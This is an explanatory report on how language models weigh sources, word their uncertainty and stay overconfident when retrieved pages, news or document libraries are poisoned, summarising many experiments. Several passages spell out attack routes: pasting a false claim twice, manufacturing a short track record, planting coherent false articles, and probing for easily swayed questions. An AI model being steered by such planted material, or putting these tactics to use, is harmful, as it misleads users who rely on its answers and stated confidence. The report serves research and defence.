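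In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried something close to a two-part rating after its director asked why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the agency put a percentage beside selected judgments, along with an A, B or C for the analyst's confidence in the source material. The agency then surveyed 750 readers and got 128 replies. Most respondents liked the percentages and said these increased their confidence in the information, but they showed "little enthusiasm" for the letters. That July, the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in one of its main products.

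This is some evidence against showing readers a source grade, but only 17% of readers replied to the survey, which measured what they liked and not whether the letters helped anyone notice a weak judgment. Readers also can't tell from a letter C what is wrong with the sources. British analysts now add a short statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. A reader is less likely to mistake this statement for a second probability.

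### Language models as readers and writers

A language model has to interpret other people's probability words as well as choose its own. Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave ten models statements in which a speaker expressed some degree of certainty about a claim, and asked how probable the speaker thought the claim was. Seven of the ten matched words to numbers much as people do. But whether the claim was true affected the models' answers much more than it affected people's. If a speaker called a true claim unlikely, the models tended to overstate how probable the speaker thought it was.

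This is another failure to separate the source from the claim. An assistant that reads a port authority's statement that a closure is "unlikely" should be able to report how sure the authority sounds, even when the assistant disagrees. If the assistant's own beliefs affect how it reads the statement, it may tell the haulier that the authority is less sure than it really is. This makes the disagreement between the sources look smaller, when it should have prompted the haulier to ring the port.

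Models have also had trouble putting their own uncertainty into words. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked models the same question repeatedly, treated consistent answers as a sign of confidence, and compared that confidence with how decisively each answer was worded. By default, the models answered decisively even when their answers varied between attempts. When asked to express uncertainty, they hedged more, but the hedges were a poor guide to which answers varied.

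Users can't easily make up for this. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

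These studies tested models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may choose their words better. The effect of length will probably last longer because it comes from readers. A deceiver can also exploit it, since a model that has read a detailed false story has more material for a long, persuasive explanation.

A model can follow an official scale if someone supplies one. The former analyst who proposed four bands gave them to ChatGPT and asked how likely Russia and Ukraine were to reach a peace deal. It answered "Possible (30–50%)". A reader who saw only "possible" could have taken it to mean almost any probability above zero, and Kent would have said the word expressed no odds at all.

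### Words, numbers or both

The usual argument for using words is that numbers look too precise. The UK government gives this reason for using terms such as "unlikely", and points out that most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data. Analysts in the Canadian unit had the same worry when a manager introduced numbers, but they got used to them. Giving a range such as "60–80%" addresses most of this objection because it doesn't imply an exact figure. Budescu and colleagues found that readers also respond to the width of a range. When they narrowed the range printed beside "very likely" to 5 points, readers' own ranges for the term shrank from 23 points to 11.

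Probability words also imply advice, which the writer may not intend. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey implicit recommendations more clearly than they convey probabilities, while numbers do the reverse. In an experiment described by Wintle and colleagues, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when its effectiveness was "some possibility" as when it was "quite uncertain", although other participants had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. An assistant therefore nudges the haulier to keep the truck at home if it says there is "some chance" of a closure, and to send it if it calls a closure "doubtful".

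Most researchers who tested both words and numerical ranges recommend giving them together. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that the research consistently criticises using words alone. But the word may add little to the range. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin expressed the likelihood in a forecast about displaced civilians as a word, a range, or both. The range alone did as well as the combination, and both did better than the word alone.

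The case for a number is stronger for an AI assistant than for an analyst, because an assistant serves many people who will never see a table of definitions and it can easily print a range every time. The word can stay for readers who dislike percentages, provided that the assistant always attaches the same range to it. The range only clarifies the estimate, which a planted page may have changed. Kent's strict use of "possible" is also still useful. If an assistant has one F6 post about an unfamiliar port and no idea how often that port closes, it would do better to say that a closure is possible and that it can't give odds than to print "40–60%", which looks like a finding that the chances are about even.

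## Do language models give weight to where a claim comes from?

Most language models give some weight to where a claim comes from, but how much varies widely between models and often doesn't match how reliable the source is. Some models can identify which of two sources has the better record but ignore that record when they answer, while others follow the source with the better record every time.

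Early work suggested that a passage's relevance mattered more than its credentials. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave five models pairs of real web passages that disagreed, for example about whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. The models' answers mostly agreed with the passage that was more relevant to the question. Adding scientific references to a passage had no effect or made the models slightly less likely to agree with it, while adding an opening line that said the text was about the question made them considerably more likely to agree. The models saw only the text of each passage, without its web address. Wan and colleagues also had models rate how convincing each passage was, but the ratings bore little relation to which passages changed the models' answers.

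### Kinds of source, and the effect of repetition

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) included sources in their tests of 13 models that anyone can download. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size). The researchers built 7,440 pairs of tables that differed on one fact, such as a person's profession. They invented the people, buildings and companies in the tables so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training.

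Schuster and colleagues first had a model choose between the two tables with no sources attached. The model then chose again with an invented source named above each table: a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media account. They measured how much the labels changed the probability the model gave each answer. They showed every pair in both orders because models also tend to favour an answer for its position.

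All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one marked as having no source. Overall, they ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of them ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's academic title, age or gender made little difference. Even when the models had the option of saying that the question couldn't be answered, most usually picked one of the two facts, although they had no information that could settle which was correct.

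Every one of these sources would get an F in the Admiralty Code, because none had a track record. The models relied on the kind of source instead. That is reasonable when they have no other information, but it lets anyone who can write the label give a claim more weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give to a message even when nothing in the conversation confirms that origin.

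Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against social media accounts that agreed with each other, in three arrangements:

| What the models saw from social media | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one account | 30 points |
| The same table twice, from two accounts | 34 points |
| One table, credited to two accounts | 6 points |

Every model switched to the social media answer in the first two arrangements but kept the government's answer in the third. Repeating the claim from the same account had a far larger effect than adding a second account, even though a second account could corroborate the claim and a repeat adds no evidence. Someone planting a false claim would therefore gain more from pasting it twice than from finding a second person to agree with it.

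Other models may handle repetition better. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that most of the models it tested heavily discounted exact repetitions. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, though, even telling models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" usually failed to restore their original ranking of sources.

Retraining worked better. The researchers kept one copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, unchanged and trained a second copy to answer prompts containing a repeated table as the first copy answered them without the repetition. A smaller part of the training penalised the second copy for changing its answers to ordinary prompts. With this training and an added instruction to consider credibility, the effect of repeating an unsourced table against a government one fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept about 72.5%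 of its original preference for the government table. The training had used only newspapers and private persons as sources, so the improvement extended to kinds of source that were not in the training data.

After retraining, the model also treated two accounts with separate tables more like two accounts sharing one table. That is right only if one account copied the other rather than finding the fact independently. The tables don't indicate which happened, so these tests can't show whether the model would still respond to real corroboration.

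### Recognising the better record and using it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave models actual records. It used 500 fictional scenarios and asked 13 models 48 questions about each, every question in a fresh conversation. In one scenario, a trusted record states which of two cabinets held a binder at 10:00. Two observers disagree about where it was later, and the model has to say which cabinet the evidence better supports as the binder's location at 14:00. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight.

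The researchers asked separately which observer had the better record and where the binder was. Then they swapped the two records, changed nothing else, and measured how far the models' choices moved towards the observer who now had the better one. These are results for five of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Identified the better record | Shift when the records were swapped |
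|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All five models could almost always identify the better source, but only some used that knowledge. The answers of Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, didn't change even when a follow-up test restated the exact counts beside the question. Its 99.5% score may also overstate how well it can tell sources apart, because when both observers had the same record, it correctly called them equal no more than 3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did so 99% of the time.

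Zhang and colleagues don't mark GPT-6 Sol's and Qwen3.8-27B's choices as right or wrong. The correct choice depends on how likely a model thinks each cabinet is before it hears from the observer. Under the yes-or-no rule, an observer who is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, and one who is right half the time has a ratio of 1. If both cabinets were equally likely beforehand, the better observer's answer has a probability of 88%, and a model that always picks the more likely answer would switch every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. But a model might assume that binders rarely move. If it started with odds of more than 7 to 1 that this one was still in its original cabinet, neither observer could change its answer, and the correct shift would be zero.

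That defence doesn't work for every model that ignored the records. Qwen3.5-27B moved by 0.7 points when the researchers swapped the records, but by 44 points when they changed the order of the paragraphs, which is no evidence of where a binder is. GPT-6 Sol moved by only 0.2 points when the order changed.

An assistant reading the web seldom gets a list of checked reports, so it has to know something about the source already. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 real news outlets. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a named outlet had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was often wrong by a factor of two or three.

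Over nearly 670,000 trials, the correlation between an outlet's reliability and how far the models changed their answers was only 0.03. The correlation with the outlet's popularity was about twice as large, at 0.07, but still tiny. Larger and newer models were no better at weighing outlets, although they were better at resisting figures that were far from the truth. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which is now well behind the best, so models released since may weigh outlets better.

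Ashkinaze and colleagues also had the models rate each outlet before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with a composite of published reliability scores, so they were only somewhat accurate. The size of the changes in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings, so the models only partly applied those ratings. Because of both weaknesses, the size of the changes had a correlation of just 0.09 with the published scores. That is still three times the usual correlation, which suggests that making a model grade a source before using its claim helps somewhat.

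### Independent evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models notice that two reports share an origin. The model received two messages that traced back either to two separate observations or to a single one. The observers either both had a good record of seven in eight or both had a chance-level record of four in eight. GPT-5.4's choices moved by 70.2 points when the messages came from separate observations, and GPT-6 Sol's moved by 0.7.

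The large gap in those figures may not mean that the older model is better at recognising corroboration. GPT-6 Sol's choices in the same test moved by 94.3 points depending on whether the observers had the good record or the chance-level one, which left at most 6 points for anything else to change. Bayes' rule can justify this pattern, because reports from observers who are right half the time carry no information, whether there are one or two, while a single report from a good observer may be enough to decide the answer.

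GPT-5.4 moved by only 10.9 points in response to the observers' records. Its average response to independence was 70.2, so it must have moved by at least 40 points even when both observers had been right only half the time. If two observers are only guessing, their agreement is not evidence that they are right. However, eight cases are too few to prove that an observer is guessing, and someone who assumes that most observers are competent could reasonably give their agreement some weight.

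A second test separated repetition from corroboration more directly:

| Model | Same message repeated | Same observation through a second messenger | A separate second observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |

Each column shows the points added by that change alone. Here GPT-6 Sol responded strongly to independent evidence, so its 0.7 in the first test doesn't mean it can't recognise such evidence. It also became less convinced when a message was merely repeated. A repeated message is no more likely to be false than a single one, so becoming less convinced is no better justified than becoming more convinced, though it would be harder for an attacker to exploit.

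These scenarios state who passed on whose observation, but in the port example the assistant has to infer that three news pages all copied one anonymous post. Software can't easily detect such copying by comparing the meaning of texts. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), standard measures of similarity in meaning rated independent reports of an event nearly as close to the original story as rewrites of it. A filter that removed similar pages would discard real corroboration along with the copies. The study instead links rewrites by their shared names and quotations.

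### Telling a model how to weigh evidence

Since several models knew which source was better and didn't use the knowledge, Zhang and colleagues tried telling them to. They added text just before the final question for three Qwen models. One version restated the relevant facts in prose, and another arranged the same facts by source. A third added a general principle to the arranged facts. It told the model to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened. It also said that repeats of the same evidence are not corroboration, and that the order of the text alone shouldn't decide the answer. A control version added irrelevant text of similar length. The table gives the shift, in points, when the observers' records were swapped:

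| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts arranged by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Arranged facts and the principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, and arranging them neatly added little. The principle helped these models most, adding 39.2 points in one and 47.2 in the other. The smallest model still ignored the records, but the principle raised its response to a separate second observation from 36.2 points to 58.2. On questions where a trusted record settled the answer, all three models stayed at 100% throughout.

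A few sentences of instruction could therefore get the larger models to consider the records they had neglected. This is weaker evidence of good judgment, because the researchers had told the models to consider reliability. A model can follow that instruction and still give the evidence too much or too little weight. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for reports that share a source, between complying with a rule and producing probabilities closer to the exact answer.

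### How far a claim should move a model

A model's choice between two answers shows which way it leans but not how strongly. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models lean in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* They took four-option multiple-choice questions and added a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", where X might be right or wrong. They ran each question hundreds of times with and without the hint and compared how often the model chose the hinted option.

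A hint's effect is measured as the change in an answer's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because on that scale a given piece of evidence should add the same amount whatever the starting probability. A professor's hint added an average of 3.86 in Qwen 3.5-2B and 3.42 in Gemma 4-E2B, while a hint from "my dog" added 2.40 and 2.08. For Qwen, the dog hint would raise an answer from 50% to about 92%. In one run, Qwen wrote in its reasoning, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

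Nobody has a likelihood ratio for a dog, so Guo and colleagues ran another test with a known correct response. They told the model that a predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If option X is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If some other option is correct, the predictor names X with probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the correct shift:

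shift in log-odds = log(3r/(1 − r))

The formula includes a 3 because wrong predictions are spread over three options. A predictor who is right 25% of the time is guessing, so the formula gives a shift of zero. One who is right 40% of the time doubles the odds of the predicted option, though the same accuracy on a yes-or-no question would count against the claim. If accuracy is below 25%, the hint should make the model less likely to choose the option.

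| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

Raising a predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the shift, but it added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Qwen's response to a 95% predictor was almost exactly right, but it gave too much weight to bad predictors. According to the formula, its response to a 5% predictor would have been correct for one that is right about 81% of the time. Gemma barely distinguished between predictors. It treated the 5% predictor as if it were right about 60% of the time and the 95% predictor as if it were right about 69% of the time.

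Reasonable doubt about the stated accuracy, which the prompt doesn't prove, would pull the shift towards zero but couldn't justify a large positive one. When the professor said that the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models could therefore act on a plain denial, but they didn't treat an answer of X from a predictor who is nearly always wrong as evidence against X.

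Guo and colleagues also attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". Both models still moved towards the hinted answer, by about 0.44 in log-odds on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 61%. A hint from a known deceiver should lower belief in the answer or leave it unchanged.

In a further test, they placed the hint inside a passage that looked like a retrieved web page and added a warning not to rely on it. The warning reduced the effect of a professor's hint on Qwen from 3.67 to 1.71, which would still raise a probability of 50% to 85%.

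The models were also easier to sway on some questions than on others, largely regardless of who gave the hint. On the fifth of Qwen's questions where a friend's hint had worked best, the malicious hint raised the rate of the suggested wrong answer by 19 points, compared with 6 points on a random selection. An attacker could therefore use harmless-looking questions to find where a model is easiest to sway. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports the related danger that models adopt a source's error more often when they already found it plausible.

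These results come from models with only 2 to 4 billion parameters, because running each question hundreds of times on a large model is expensive. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports a similar failure in two models with 8 billion parameters. Neither initially discounted a less reliable source's statement, though one dropped it as contrary evidence came in.

Much larger models do respond to stated accuracy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 false suggestions from sources with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90%. The models followed the suggestion more often as the stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the source's. The models therefore gave more weight to more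 credible sources, but the study doesn't establish that they gave the right amount, because the researchers counted changed answers and didn't compare the changes with a formula like the one above.

### What would count as good behaviour?

It is hard to say how much weight a model should give a source, because many of these tests have no correct answer. Schuster and colleagues report how their models ranked sources but do not recommend a ranking. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but they point out that outside interests can capture an institution and that people with little power are sometimes more credible than the official account. A model that always put governments first would have been wrong about the port last year, when the authority denied a closure and then shut the gates.

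Ashkinaze and colleagues propose three minimum standards. A model should shift its answer further when the source is more reliable, and when the claim would bring it closer to the truth. It should also keep a correct answer when someone contradicts it. In their survey of 299 American users, most agreed with all three.

An objection from Shapira and colleagues applies to the standards that refer to the truth. The truth isn't available to a model when it answers, so they would judge it by the support available at the time. Answers are sometimes wrong despite good evidence, or right by luck. An assistant that accepted the authority's denial last year was wrong about the closure, but it may still have weighed its sources properly. Marking it down for the result would train it to discount a source that is nearly always right. Results matter over many cases, because a model that weighs sources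 well should be right more often than one that doesn't.

Counting how often a model gives way is also not enough. Shapira and colleagues compared suggestions from users with suggestions from sources that the prompt described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the users' suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy sources', while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake, so Opus 5 rejected many good corrections. A model that accepted every suggestion would have finished with half its answers right, and so would a model that rejected every one. Instructions meant to stop models from giving way to users also made them accept fewer corrections from good sources.

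The same difficulty applies to track records. GPT-6 Sol's complete switch is a sensible response to Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, where nobody has a motive to lie. But a record of eight cases is weak evidence of accuracy. If two equally accurate observers each judged eight cases and got 11 right between them, luck alone would split their scores seven to four or more unevenly about 28% of the time.

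A short record is also easy to manufacture. Suppose the freight speculator's account correctly announces eight minor berth changes, while the port authority has been right about seven of its last eight announcements. The account then reports a closure, and the authority denies it. A model that always follows the better record would side with the speculator, who needed only eight true but unimportant posts to control the answer. Ignoring records would prevent this trick, but the model would then also miss an honest newcomer who was right every time.

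A better test would therefore vary the motive as well as the record. Researchers could give a model two sources with equally good histories, one of which stands to profit if people believe its latest claim, and ask for a probability instead of a choice. The model should give that claim less weight but treat the source's routine reports as before. Schuster, Zhang, Guo and their colleagues vary the kind of source, its record, its stated accuracy and its declared malice, but none of them tests a source with a good record and a new reason to lie.

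## What happens to a model's stated confidence when its inputs are poisoned?

In most experiments, planted material makes a model much less accurate while its confidence falls only a little or rises. Good calibration on honest inputs gives little protection. A model can go from being right nearly every time to being wrong most of the time and still report about 80% confidence in its answers. Most of the evidence concerns false text that a model reads while it answers, and much less concerns false text in training data.

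### Measuring the error

The usual measure for AI systems is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each group they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, counting larger groups for more:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

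The calibration error in the Brier score squares these gaps and ECE doesn't, so the two can't be compared directly.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about ports, first from honest pages and then after someone has planted false ones. Both times it states 95% confidence in 60 answers and 70% in the other 40.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, honest pages | Gap | Right, poisoned pages | Gap |
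|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 (95%) | 0 points | 30 (50%) | 45 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 (65%) | 5 points | 20 (50%) | 20 points |

The ECE is 2 points on the honest pages (0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5) and 35 points on the poisoned ones (0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 20). On the poisoned pages, the assistant's 95% answers are also right no more often than its 70% answers. ECE doesn't measure this total loss of discrimination.

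The result also depends on how researchers read the model's confidence. There are four common ways:

| Method | What researchers do |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Take the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer |
| Agreement between samples | Ask the same question many times and see how often the answer stays the same |
| A stated number | Ask the model for a percentage or a rating |
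| Wording | Judge how firmly the model phrases its answer |

The way a model is asked for its confidence can greatly change the figure it gives. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) asked Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, for one overall confidence figure, which averaged 87% to 89% on two sets of questions. When they asked it to rate each step of its reasoning first, the overall figure fell to about 60%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) combines words and numbers by having the model choose from ten phrases, each printed beside a range, such as "Likely" for 60–70%.

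### Calibration on clean inputs

Without an attacker, calibration ranges from excellent to very poor. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, tested four models that quickly pick an action and return a probability with it. The models' ECE was between 1.7 and 3.4 points on simple calculations from figures on a web page. All four were slightly underconfident on average, like the Canadian analysts.

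Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found much worse calibration in four small open models answering factual questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Average ECE ranged from 41 to 58 points, depending on the model and the search method. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues' pages always contained the figures needed for the right answer, while a Wikipedia search can easily return passages that don't contain the answer.

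Language models are often overconfident even without retrieval. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, found overconfidence in most of the 29 models they tested. The best-calibrated estimates came from methods that accounted for whether a model changed its answer when the researchers rephrased the statement. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that four families of open models stated higher confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers. Ranking answers by stated confidence gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.28 to 0.36, where 0.5 is chance.

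### A false comment on a web page

Li and colleagues then tested their four well-calibrated models under attack. They built 1,440 tasks, each on a page with original figures, a comment from an outsider and a set of answer buttons. In one task, the model has to judge whether A is greater than B, and the original figures are 2 for A and 3 for B. In one poisoned version, the outsider comments that somebody has verified that A is greater. In another, the outsider comments that A really stands for −2 and B for −3, which would make A greater. The original figures stay on the page throughout.

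The table shows how often each model was right, followed by its average confidence:

| Model | Clean page | Comment gives a false answer | Comment misinterprets the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 95% right, 93% confident | 37% right, 83% confident | 37% right, 76% confident |
| Jev 1.14 | 96% right, 95% confident | 80% right, 86% confident | 27% right, 80% confident |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 79% right, 77% confident | 34% right, 79% confident | 45% right, 55% confident |
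| Microsoft Decision-1 | 94% right, 90% confident | 43% right, 89% confident | 40% right, 79% confident |

Average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.6 points on clean pages to 36.7 with a false answer and 36.1 with a false interpretation. Nearly all of the error under attack is overconfidence, since every model's ECE is within two points of its average confidence minus its accuracy.

Jev 1.13, from TypeSafe AI, got 1,365 of the clean tasks right. The false answer made it get 838 of those wrong, and it gave at least 80% confidence to 631 of the wrong choices. A user who accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence would have accepted about three-quarters of these errors. Li and colleagues found that a stricter threshold could raise the error rate among accepted answers.

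Two models were partial exceptions. The false answers mostly failed to mislead Jev 1.14, although the false interpretations misled it more often than they misled any other model. OpenAI's Luna Decisions became much less confident when the comment misinterpreted the figures, which kept its ECE to 12 points. A calibrated model should become less confident when a page is confusing, but Luna Decisions was still wrong more often than right.

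These models choose without writing out any reasoning, so slower models may do better. On a sample of 96 poisoned pages, Luna Decisions was right 29% of the time, while the general version of GPT-6 Luna, which has the same base model, was right 83% of the time after writing about 30 tokens of reasoning.

Every page in the poisoned sets carried a false comment, which would be very unusual in ordinary use. If one page in a hundred carried a false answer, Jev 1.13 would be right 94.2% of the time overall with an average confidence of 92.9%, so it would still look slightly underconfident. Average calibration can therefore hide an attack, as an average Brier score can.

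### Planted documents

A master's thesis by He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, studies a system that answers questions about UK building rules from a library of official documents. The 150 test questions cover topics such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The attack added passages with false values to the library.

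In one experiment, the share of fully correct answers fell 21.6 points with the poisoned library, from 89.6% to 68.0%, while the share of strongly asserted answers fell only 4.3 points. The answers contained about as many hedging words as before, so an architect reading them would have had almost no sign that anything had changed.

A separate experiment asked the model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 5:

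| Measure | Clean library | Poisoned library |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated 5 | 95% | 75% |
| Share of those that were fully correct | 91.4% | 61.6% |
| ECE | 10.4 points | 30.9 points |
| Ranking measure (0.5 is chance) | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The model became less confident overall and gave the top rating to fewer answers. But it lowered its ratings about as much for right answers as for wrong ones, so the ratings no longer helped a reader tell them apart. The attack targeted only half of the questions, and on those a top rating was probably even less reliable than the 61.6% figure suggests.

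Planted news can do similar damage to forecasts. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested small open models on 500 questions about real events whose outcomes were already known. The models searched a collection of 17.4 million news articles and gave a probability for each event. Five planted articles arguing against its original forecast worsened the best forecaster's Brier score from 0.184 to 0.372, past the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Five balanced articles on the same topics raised the score only to 0.227, so most of the damage came from what the planted articles claimed. In one case, the forecast probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent rose from 15% to 95%.

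The models were weak forecasters even with clean news. Only 15% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always said 15% would have had a Brier score of 0.127, better than any of the models. The Brier score alone also doesn't show how much of the damage was to calibration.

The score can even improve during an attack. When all the planted articles argued that events would not happen, the same forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.177. The models had been overestimating the chances of most events, so pushing their forecasts down made them more accurate on average. An attacker who wanted people to overlook a real danger could therefore plant reassuring articles without worsening the forecaster's score.

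Liu and colleagues also tested contradictory passages by giving two models a passage with the correct answer, then adding two that supported a wrong one. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose, but average stated confidence stayed about the same. The models apparently chose one answer and stated as much confidence in it as if the passages had agreed.

### More persuasive lies, and attacks that lower confidence

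The effect of false evidence depends heavily on its quality. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, asked seven models to rate their belief in false claims from 1 to 5. On the hardest claims, a crude first draft of fabricated evidence lowered GPT-5's average rating slightly, from 1.94 with no supporting evidence to 1.72. After three rounds of revision to remove conflicts with well-known facts, the evidence raised the average to 3.91. Revised evidence raised belief scores by an average of 93% across the seven models, and by 119.6% for GPT-5.

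This study didn't measure calibration, which would require true claims as well as false ones. Some increase in belief may also have been reasonable, because a model that can't check a well-made report and has no particular reason to suspect it should usually become somewhat more confident in its claims. But GPT-5's confidence rose worryingly far on evidence from sources it had no reason to trust.

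Written reasoning increased belief in false claims here. Alibaba's Qwen-turbo gave false claims belief scores 23.1% higher with reasoning on than with it off. Li and colleagues' tasks included the true figures, so a model that reasoned could check the comment against them. Wan and colleagues' models had little to check the evidence against, and more reasoning mainly gave them more chances to work out how that evidence supported the claim.

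High confidence before an attack doesn't mean that a model will resist one. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a version of Qwen3 had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Whether the model also knew related facts was a somewhat better predictor. When other AI agents gave it false answers, accuracy fell by 18 points on the questions where it knew the related facts best and by 29 points where it knew them worst. Like grading a claim's credibility, this test compares an answer with the other things the model knows.

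An attacker can also lower a model's stated confidence, which could make a true answer look doubtful. Obadinma and Zhu searched for small changes to a prompt, such as typos and synonyms, that kept its meaning but made models less confident. The changes cut average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers too. On one set of questions, Llama-3-8B's average fell from 84% to 61%. Typos and synonyms are not evidence about the answer, so the drop was unjustified. The study used models that are now old and measured average confidence, not calibration. The attacker also needs access to the question or the model's instructions, which is harder than getting a page into the search results.

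### Why confidence survives a false document

A language model generates text by estimating how probable each token is given the text so far. If a planted page states an answer plainly, the words of that answer become more probable. Repeated attempts then agree more often, and when the model has to give its confidence as a percentage, its context contains plenty of support for the answer. The stated confidence mostly reflects how well the answer fits that context, which the page's writer controls.

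In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) observed the first two effects in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They replaced two of the five passages it retrieved with planted ones. The average probability of the words in its answers went up, and ten attempts at the same question became more alike. The model's attention (the weight its calculations give to each part of the text) also concentrated on the planted passages. Ren and colleagues didn't compute ECE, but their results suggest that a user couldn't detect this kind of attack from token probabilities or agreement between samples.

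He's thesis gives an even clearer example, in which a second model checked whether each answer followed from the passages it cited. Without a filter to remove the planted passages, this checker was more confident about wrong answers than right ones, with a ranking measure of 0.21. The checker was working properly, because the planted passages did support the wrong answers.

A model can be well calibrated on clean inputs and badly overconfident on poisoned ones because its calibration depends on coherent inputs usually being true. With honest pages, it is sensible to be more confident when everything fits together, since independent writers who describe the same event accurately will usually agree. But a deceiver can also make false pages fit together.

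Besides coherence, the amount of text may also influence stated confidence. Liu and colleagues found that adding irrelevant passages to a correct one raised it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that stated confidence varied more with how the researchers framed the instructions than with what the model knew. The attacker's tone can also have an effect. In *Battling Misinformation*, Sakib, Das and Ahmed (2025) found that six of eight small models accepted a false statement more often after "As we know" than after "I think", while the other two did the opposite.

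In *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-5-mini mostly declined to answer when its documents were poisoned, while several open models often repeated the planted answer. Declining is much safer than repeating a lie, but an attacker who only wants to suppress a true answer still succeeds.

### Poisoned training data

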